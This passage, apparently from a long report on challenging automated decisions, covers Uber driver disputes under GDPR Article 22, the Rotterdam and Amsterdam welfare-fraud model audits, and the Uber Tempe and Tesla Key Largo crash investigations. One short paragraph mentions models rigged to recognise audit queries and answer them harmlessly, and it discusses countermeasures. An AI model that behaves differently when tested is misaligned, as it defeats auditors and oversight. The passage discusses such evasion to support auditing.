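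In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The new text would let a company leave a decision to software even if a human could have made it.

### From an explanation to a reversal

A successful challenge requires more than an explanation. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no explanation, no evidence, no forum, no standard to argue from, or no remedy. The table applies these to the driver who avoided the closed bridge.

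| Step | What the driver needs | What happened in the real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | To learn that Uber objects to ten detours | Uber's notices said only that it had found fraud |
| Evidence | The date and route of each trip, and how the software decides that a detour is unnecessary | By October 2023 Uber had still not explained the automated part of two dismissals |
| Forum | Somebody independent who can hear him | Dutch courts heard the drivers, but arbitration clauses stopped three US lawsuits against Uber and Lyft |
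| Standard | A rule on what counts as fraud and how sure Uber must be | Article 22 governs how Uber decides, not what counts as fraud |
| Remedy | His account and his lost earnings | One order for reinstatement, one for information, and a fine that does not compensate drivers |

The missing standard on fraud may matter most to the driver. Even if he proves that software alone dismissed him, Uber can have a qualified employee hear his side and dismiss him again, and Article 22 will no longer help him. To keep his account, he has to win the argument about the detours, and for that he needs the trip records.

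The GDPR entitles drivers to request their own data, which can provide some of this evidence. The Swiss group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers make such requests and is now preparing a claim for compensation. Pooling drivers' data can also reveal patterns that no driver could see alone. In a separate class action over pay, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* cites a preliminary analysis of trip data that drivers had requested from Uber. The analysis found that hourly earnings fell under automated pay-setting for 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in the data, who lost an average of €7,508 a year. The claimants commissioned the analysis, and no court has tested it yet.

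### What 168 disputes can show

Stewart argues that evidence is the step existing law neglects most. He collected 168 disputes. Of those that had ended, complainants who obtained at least some evidence won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. He counted a case as won if it led to a judgment or injunction for the complainant, a formal finding against the operator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Complainants with evidence won 94 per cent of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none.

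A single researcher coded all the cases. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, his judgments about access to evidence matched in 47. This shows that he was consistent, but another researcher might have coded the cases differently. Some of his choices are doubtful. His text says that complainants had evidence and still lost in disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, but his database lists all three as cases without evidence. According to the database, complainants without evidence won 1 of 14 cases. Errors like these wouldn't close the gap in success rates between complainants with and without evidence, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

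The Dutch litigation against Uber and a rival, Ola, is counted as four separate wins, three of them with full access to evidence, although a judge found in October 2023 that Uber was still withholding information. The bigger problem is that those drivers had sued for information. If a court order to hand over evidence counts both as obtaining evidence and as winning, the two will be correlated whether or not evidence helps anybody to win.

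Selection would be a problem even if the coding were perfect. In a hypothetical set of 100 complaints, 50 are strong and 50 are weak, and evidence does not affect the result. Strong complaints succeed 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent. Judges can often tell the two apart, so they grant access to evidence in 40 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones.

| | Strong cases won | Weak cases won | Total won |
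|---|---|---|---|
| With evidence | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Without evidence | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Complainants with evidence win more than twice as often, though the evidence had no effect on the outcomes. If the ten people with weak cases read the evidence and give up, their cases disappear from the count and the win rate for those with evidence rises to 80 per cent. Lawyers can also bias the comparison in the other direction by turning away clients who cannot prove anything, because those failures are never recorded in a database.

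The pattern arose in another way in the US drivers' lawsuits. An arbitration clause, which sends a dispute to a private hearing instead of a court, ended those lawsuits before the drivers could demand any evidence. The clause therefore explains both the lack of evidence and the defeat, and more evidence alone would not have won them the case. Complainants in six cases against online platforms lost despite full access to evidence, mostly because a US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability.

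Stewart concedes that he cannot tell from his figures what causes complainants to win. He bases his case for a right to evidence on fairness, arguing that people should lose because the evidence is against them, not because they never got to see it. That argument doesn't depend on the statistics and seems stronger without them.

### A right to test the system

Stewart calls his proposed right to reruns counterfactual interrogation. A person could ask for it within 30 days of a bad decision and test up to 50 altered versions of the inputs. The company would return a score, a margin of error and a ranking for each version, and would have to keep its logs for three years. The allowance of 50 versions resembles the repeated queries that Huang and Grote recommend, but Stewart also says a result should trigger an appeal if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance or moves the person's ranking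 by more than 15 percentile points. The company would then have to justify the difference, and an adjudicator would decide whether the justification was good enough.

His example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. If she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. If she changes her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon, it rises to 0.58. These results are good grounds for asking questions, but they are hard to interpret. The new name changes her apparent sex and ethnicity together, so she cannot tell which one mattered. When she changes the graduation year, her application still lists 25 years of experience, which someone who graduated in 2011 could hardly have. Her score may have risen because of this unlikely combination and not because she seemed younger. She would do better to change the year and the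 experience together, then separately.

### Gaming, cost and secrecy

Companies will object that people could use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1 per cent of a typical system's possible inputs, and that US civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without teaching anyone to evade the rules. The percentage is not very reassuring, because a cheat needs only one useful fact. If Uber's software flags a driver after some number of detours between 1 and 64, he can find the exact number with six queries by halving the range each time.

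Stewart makes an exception for fraud detection, where he would let only licensed representatives run the tests, possibly after a delay. This precaution is sensible, but it would have kept the Amsterdam drivers, whom Uber accused of fraud, from using the quick, free procedure he designed for people without lawyers. A driver with low ratings has a better claim to direct access, since knowing the cut-off would mostly encourage him to please his passengers.

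Companies could also cheat by building systems that recognise test queries and answer them harmlessly, as Slack and colleagues' rigged models did. Stewart proposes unannounced audits with unfamiliar tests, logs showing whether the system treats tests differently, and penalties if it does. These remedies depend on a regulator that has enough staff and is willing to investigate.

Stewart compares the cost with that of disputes over US credit records. Consumers file roughly 8 million of these a year, which at his estimate of $5 to $10 each comes to $40–80 million. He expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. This is a guess, and correcting a credit record is simpler than keeping every old version of a model working. To rerun a detour flag, Uber might also need the map and traffic data from that day. People who don't know what to test would also need help,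 which Stewart wants public money to pay for.

Secrecy is a weaker objection to testing than to publishing a formula, because the company discloses only results. Testers would still be able to work out a formula with few inputs, as they did with the lender's after three questions. But courts have refused to let Uber use trade secrets as a reason to explain nothing, and a test reveals less than the factors and weights that the Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose.

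Even a perfect test can show only how the software treats the data it has. A representative could remove the eight trips that avoided the bridge and show that the flag disappears, but if the software has no input for closed roads, no query will show that the detours were honest. The driver has to explain that himself to someone who can restore his account.

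## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: auditing welfare-fraud models

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which people on welfare to investigate for fraud. Journalists used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the complete model, the code that built it and, by accident, data on the people it was trained on. Amsterdam built a model that people can read for a similar purpose, and tested it for bias before relying on it.

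### How Rotterdam's model worked

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. The model gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. Braun's team audited the model for Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, which published the results with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

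The model was a gradient boosting machine, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Like the tree lender's model, it had 500 trees, but its trees produced numbers instead of votes. Each tree used up to nine questions to reach its number, and the model combined the numbers into a score.

The 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. About 20 concerned language, and 54 recorded caseworkers' judgements. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) explains that the system converted any written comment to a 1 and a blank field to a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

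The model learned from 12,707 past investigations. Investigators had found a breach of the rules in about half of them, compared with about 21 per cent when the city picked people at random. Only 52 of the people investigated were under 27, although a representative sample would have contained about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher.

### What the city already knew

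The city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the model in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The auditors said nobody could trace how the developers had settled ethical questions. They warned that low literacy, one of the inputs, could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city had no guidelines for evaluating its algorithms and did not check whether they worked better than older methods.

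Rotterdam's code contained a test for whether the model flagged some groups more than others. The city never ran it, but says it ran similar tests, found bias and changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits the journalists with forcing the suspension, but they published their findings more than a year after it.

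Lighthouse Reports (2023) says that its journalists sent over 100 information requests across a dozen countries and that Rotterdam disclosed more than anyone else. The city first released the code, a list of inputs and its internal evaluations. It handed over the model itself in 2022, when it faced a possible court case. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising each input instead. The code behind the charts turned out to contain the real records, without names. Rotterdam asked the journalists to delete them, and they decided to wait until after publication to do so. They never obtained the outcome of each investigation, which limited what they could conclude.

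### Following one person through the model

The journalists began with Sara, an invented single mother of two, and a simplified decision tree. Because Sara is a woman, she goes down a branch that uses information about her relationship, children and home. A man would go down another branch, which uses different information. This shows how one input can change which other inputs matter, but the model has 500 trees, so a single tree cannot explain a score.

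They then started with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man and changed it step by step until it matched Sara's. Rank 30,000 was the riskiest, and anyone ranked above 27,000 was likely to be investigated.

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Make him a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Give her two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Make her single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
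| Give her trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The last change takes her over the line, but that does not make money the main reason, because the size of each step depends on the order of the changes, as with SHAP. The ranks are also approximate, because the journalists did not have the city's full list. They instead generated 30,000 random scores from a bell curve with the average and spread that the city gave them. Scores are crowded in the middle of such a curve, so a small rise there moves a person many places.

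The model selected Pepita Ceelie, who is 61, for investigation in 2021. The investigation lasted more than five months and found no wrongdoing. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes how she entered her details into the journalists' reconstruction of the model, which starts with average values for all 315 inputs. Her score began at 0.35. It rose to 0.42 when she entered that she had no plan for finding work, and fell to 0.39 when she added her 20 years in the same house. Changing the sex from male to female raised it to 0.51. Adding her adult son and her divorce brought it to 0.64, which counted as high risk.

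This is good evidence of how the model treats someone like Ceelie, but weaker evidence of why the city picked her. She supplied the details herself, and the city's file may have been different. Any input she left unchanged also kept its average value. To explain the actual decision, someone would have to run the model on her file as it stood in 2021.

### Averages, groups and invented people

To measure an input's effect across everyone, the journalists made copies of the whole dataset. In one copy they made everybody a man, in another they made everybody a woman, and they ran both through the model. Statisticians call the average score at each value of an input its partial dependence:

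PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of people, and xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for person i's real values on every input except j. The sum runs over all n people, with input j set to v for each. Plotting PDⱼ(v) for a range of values gives a curve. The journalists varied age in ten-year steps, and the average score fell from 0.559 at the youngest age to 0.45 at the oldest. Recording everyone as a woman instead of a man raised the average by almost 0.02.

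Partial dependence shows an average, which can hide large effects on individuals. Suppose changing the sex from male to female raises one person's score from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers another's from 0.5 to 0.4. The average is 0.45 both times, so the curve is flat, although each person's score changed by 0.1. Ceelie's score seems to have risen by up to 0.1 when she changed the sex, about five times the average effect. Partial dependence is therefore a global explanation and a poor guide to any one decision. Plotting a separate line for each person would show the differences.

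The journalists also compared real groups without changing anybody's data, and the results often differed.

| Characteristic | Real groups | Same people, with only this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Flagged at 1.7 times the overall rate | 1.09 times the overall rate, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Flagged almost twice as often as those who had | More than 1.5 times as often |

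Most of the gap for parents came from factors that tend to accompany having children, such as a past relationship. The right-hand column shows whether having children itself counted against a parent, while the left-hand column shows whether the system burdens parents as a group. Both matter under Dutch equality law, which prohibits indirect as well as direct discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

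Finally, the journalists changed several characteristics at once. When they gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26 per cent of them, over five times as many as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man. They had built these profiles partly from characteristics they already knew raised the score, so the ratio shows how differently the model could score two people, not how it treated the average migrant mother.

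### People who could not exist

As with LIME and SHAP, changing one input at a time can create impossible people, such as someone recorded as both childless and a parent of two. The journalists found more than 130 rules linking the inputs, so they changed linked inputs together. They also repeated their tests on artificial data that imitated the patterns in the real records and got mostly similar results. But some odd combinations remained, such as people over 60 with a young child.

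Nobody has suggested that Rotterdam rigged its model to exploit such cases, but a model's output is unreliable where it had few training examples. When the journalists changed the data to make all 12,707 people young, most of the resulting scores were based on a few dozen real cases. The scores are still what the model would have given, and the city did use it on young people, but they are almost no evidence of whether young people break the rules more often.

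Without the outcomes, the journalists could not count errors by group the way ProPublica had for COMPAS. The city's evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than picking people at random. If random checks find a breach in 21 cases out of 100, the model would find about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated with no breach found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the audit, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure but a fair description of the model's practical value.

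### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Smart Check screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators. It used only 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine.

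Such a model has one curve for each input. It reads a number off each curve, adds the numbers to a starting value and converts the total s into a score between 0 and 1:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅), and score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The software builds the curves from many small trees that correct one another's errors, much as Rotterdam's model did, but each tree uses only one input. Adding up all the trees for one input gives its curve. Some versions also include terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can read as a grid.

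Suppose the starting value is −0.3. An applicant's assets add 0.4, her three addresses add 0.5, her earlier benefits subtract 0.2, and the other inputs add nothing. The total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60. Amsterdam flagged applications above 0.56, so the model flags hers. If two of the addresses are clerical errors, and a single address adds nothing, her total drops to −0.1 and her score to 0.48. She can show that the errors caused the flag. Unless the model has a term for pairs of inputs, the same correction would lower any other applicant's total by 0.5, so the curve gives the effect of addresses for each applicant as well as on average. Ceelie could not have learned the effect of her sex from such a curve.

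### Bias before and during the pilot

The model's readability helped people argue about which inputs it should use. When the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, the council persuaded it to use fewer inputs and leave out age. The council still opposed the project, and wrote in March 2022 that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment should stop.

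The city found the bias by counting errors, not by reading curves. It ran the model on about a year of past applications, and experts checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The first model produced these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |
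| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 26% | 44% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse by that measure, though Dutch applicants did by the second. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be flagged needlessly as those with a Western one. The city could have run the same count on a model with 500 unreadable trees if it knew the outcomes and each applicant's nationality.

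*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that Rotterdam could have identified its model's biases before using it by examining the categories built into it. That is convincing for inputs such as Dutch fluency. But Amsterdam examined its model's inputs, left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, and the model was still biased.

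To reduce the gap in needless flags by nationality, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. Counting each problem case as 1.25 cases for the first group and 0.83 for the second gives 50 in each. Reversing these weights for applicants without problems keeps each group's total at 100. The model then can't learn to associate one nationality with more problems. On the past applications, this removed most of the gap in needless flags by nationality, but it widened the gap on the second measure, and parents, who already received more needless flags, fared even worse.

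The pilot ran from June to August 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications, and people whom the model flagged now faced real investigations. The direction of the bias reversed. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at identifying those who warranted it.

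Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold too low. Over half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A low threshold could explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 of 800 women and 131 of 800 men, a model that treated both sexes alike would still show a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time. It is also unclear what to compare the results with, because the Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced them.

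In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing, but could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

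### Were past investigations a fair target?

In Rotterdam, the journalists had individual records but no outcomes. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received the outcomes only as totals. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, this arrangement could let outsiders audit other public systems without seeing private files.

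Even with all the materials, auditors could not have learned from the models whether past investigations were fair examples to train on. Rotterdam had found some of its training cases through anonymous tips and others by checking whole categories, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips catch more breaches than category checks and neighbours mostly report women, the model will learn to associate women with cheating. The training data also gave the same label to people who had committed fraud and people who had misread a form. Amsterdam admitted that its staff had to use their own judgement to decide which applications were worth investigating.

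Random checks would settle part of this, because they show how often each group breaks the rules regardless of whom officials suspect. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (roughly, "risk profiling for welfare re-examinations"), recommend that cities continue random checks indefinitely. But these checks cannot determine whether submitting a form late should count as the same offence as hiding a salary, so the council has to decide that before anyone trains a model.

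### What people were told

Rotterdam's court of audit found that residents invited to an investigation could not clearly see what part the algorithm had played. El Aazani and colleagues, who included staff of two ombudsmen's offices, concluded that objecting was practically impossible. They imagined the city having to write a letter telling a resident how many trees had selected them for their age and how many for their living arrangements. Even that letter would be wrong, because boosted trees produce numbers that are added together, and no tree selects anyone. The committee wanted letters to read "you were selected because you are between these ages and live in this type of housing", which would require a much simpler model.

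A man whom the Pulitzer Center calls Oran asked for his file and waited five months for his scores. The scores put him in the riskiest 15 per cent, but the file showed that the city had selected him through a check on single men, not through the model. He had been fighting an accusation of fraud over loans from a relative, and after two appeals the city had to return €6,000. He won without the audit, and a perfect explanation of his score would not have helped him.

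Neither the city nor the journalists mention any past decision Rotterdam reopened because of the audit. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the council, the city said it had paused work on a replacement model and denied having wrongly branded anyone a fraudster. Income advisers conducted every re-examination the same way, whether the person was selected by the model or at random, and most of the errors found were mistakes that needed correcting.

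That answers the charge that the model decided who was guilty, but it doesn't address the harm to people like Ceelie, who spent five months under investigation despite having done nothing wrong. And if two people made the same mistake on a form and the model flagged only the one with poor Dutch, only that person would have received a bill, even after a fair interview.

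## Uber and Tesla crashes: reconstructing decisions from recorded data

Nobody reran Rotterdam's model on the city's 2021 file on Pepita Ceelie. Cars with driving software can keep a much fuller record of what they did. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators used such a record to explain most of what the software had done. After a Tesla killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, her family spent years trying to obtain that car's record.

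### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Experimental software that Uber had installed was driving the car, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the software's log of the approach.

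| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
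| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions were poor. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

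If a car's sensors find a pedestrian 8 metres to the left of the car's path, and 6.5 metres from it one second later, she is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach that path in a little over four seconds. Without the first reading, the software cannot calculate her speed or tell whether she is moving. Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not recognise an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before.

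### A second without braking

Even then, the car did not brake. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the pause began.

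After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gently. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Judging from the log, the car would probably have hit Herzberg even without the pause. The recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from her when the pause began. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because those limits let the braking force build up only slowly. Under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

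The earlier failure to predict her path mattered more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped with less than half the braking force Uber allowed.

### The operator and her employer

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. Investigators could check her account against three separate records. The tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes, her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and video from inside the car showed that she had spent about a third of the driving time looking down.

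The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely used the videos to check whether operators were watching the road. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. The other contributing factors the board listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

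No one can determine from the log which of these causes was the main one because, as with the refused loan, the answer depends on the comparison used. The woman at the wheel is the main cause when compared with an attentive operator, while Uber's software is the main cause when compared with software that kept track of a pedestrian's earlier positions. The NTSB does not decide legal fault, and US law bars people from using its reports in a lawsuit for damages.

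### Reading the log instead of explaining the model

Uber had logged the software's changing classification of Herzberg and its predictions of her path. These were intermediate outputs, which the software calculated on the way to its decision, so the investigators did not need LIME, SHAP or a surrogate model. An accurate log is more faithful than a surrogate because it records the calculation that controlled the car.

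The log does not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Finding out would require examining the classifier, perhaps with a post hoc method. But Uber could fix the larger fault without knowing the reason. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object is reclassified, which helps regardless of why the classification changed.

The NTSB relied on Uber to supply the data and play it back, and an Uber employee was in the group responsible for the automation report. The investigators could check the data on the car's movements against measurements from the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, and the two sets agreed, but they had no second source for the classifications.

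Both companies also ran simulations. Volvo simulated how its emergency braking would have performed in 20 variations of the crash. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the real car was going about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo designed the system to protect pedestrians.

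Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests the later software was better, but it is weaker evidence of what went wrong because Uber had changed several things at once. A test that restored only the earlier positions would have shown how much that one fault mattered.

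Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with a second operator in the car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had also removed the one-second pause.

### The missing snapshot in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

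Tesla's control over its cars' data was already causing difficulties. After a fatal crash in California the year before, Fortune (2018) reported that the car stored its data in a format only Tesla could read. In the Key Largo case, the victims' lawyers wanted a file called a collision snapshot, which showed what the car's cameras had detected.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash, received an automatic confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence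 that contradicted it.

For years, Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the victims' lawyers retrieved the computer from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialised in recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, but the hacker objected because that could trigger a software update and overwrite the evidence. He instead worked from a forensic copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the data the car had marked for deletion, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot.

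Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. This is hard to reconcile with testimony from one of its engineers that somebody had probably deleted the central copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the victims had spent recovering the data.

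### One video, two explanations

The hacker used the data to make an annotated video for the jury. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, those distances left roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the impact. The car then planned a path straight through the parked SUV.

Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The victims' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The detection distances do not show what McGee could have done, because an alert driver might have seen the SUV well before the car's software detected it. Both explanations could be true, since either an attentive driver or a better-designed car might have avoided the crash.

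The jury partly accepted both arguments, finding in August 2025 that Tesla was 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. According to Claims Journal, Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The verdict is hard to interpret because jurors saw from the snapshot what the car had detected, but also heard how long the victims had waited for the data. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that this evidence had prejudiced the jury and that McGee alone had caused the crash.

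Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that those three states' attorneys general want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

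### What a useful record holds

The two crashes suggest what a company should keep if it wants others to be able to explain its software's decisions later.

| What to record | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Running the decision again | Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data |
| Model version | Running it on the right software | The Tempe car used version 2018.071.3p1, and Uber's software had changed by September |
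| Settings | Separating limits people chose from the model's predictions | Uber's braking limits and one-second pause |
| Intermediate outputs | Finding the step that went wrong | Herzberg's changing class and predicted path |
| Human actions | Checking what people say they did | The operator's glances and lack of input on the tablet |
| Proof that nobody altered the record | Trusting the rest | The confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot |

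Proof is the hardest of these to provide after the event, because it has to exist before anybody has a reason to tamper with the record. One method is to calculate a short code, called a hash, for each entry in a log:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the code for the previous one, and H is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes. Each code depends on all the entries before it, so deleting or editing an entry changes every later code. A company that controls the whole log could still recalculate all the codes, so it should regularly send the latest code to an outsider, such as a regulator. The method cannot show that the software recorded the right things.

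Some causes of the Tempe crash would not appear in a car's log. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that organisations should record the whole process around an automated decision, including what people did. It calls a process reviewable if its records let others assess individual decisions and the system as a whole. The framework covers four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating the results. In Uber's case, the records would include the reasons for removing the second operator and any assessment of the risk of switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

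The idea comes from English administrative law, under which judges usually ask whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the decision was right. They can check, for example, whether the official considered irrelevant information, even when the official had no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues think reviewers could often assess an automated decision in the same way, by examining the model's training data, inputs and outputs without understanding how it works.

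They do not want organisations to record everything, since that would threaten people's privacy and make the useful facts hard to find. Records should be relevant to the people who will review them, accurate, proportionate and understandable. This is sensible, but it requires organisations to predict what a future investigator will ask. They also warn that an incomplete record can point to the wrong cause. If investigators in Tempe had had the video of the operator but no classification log, they might have blamed her and missed the software fault.

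In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) propose a similar chain of records for AI agents, whose actions investigators may need to replay. The chain runs from the source data through the agent's decision and action to the action's effects.

### The AI Act's six months

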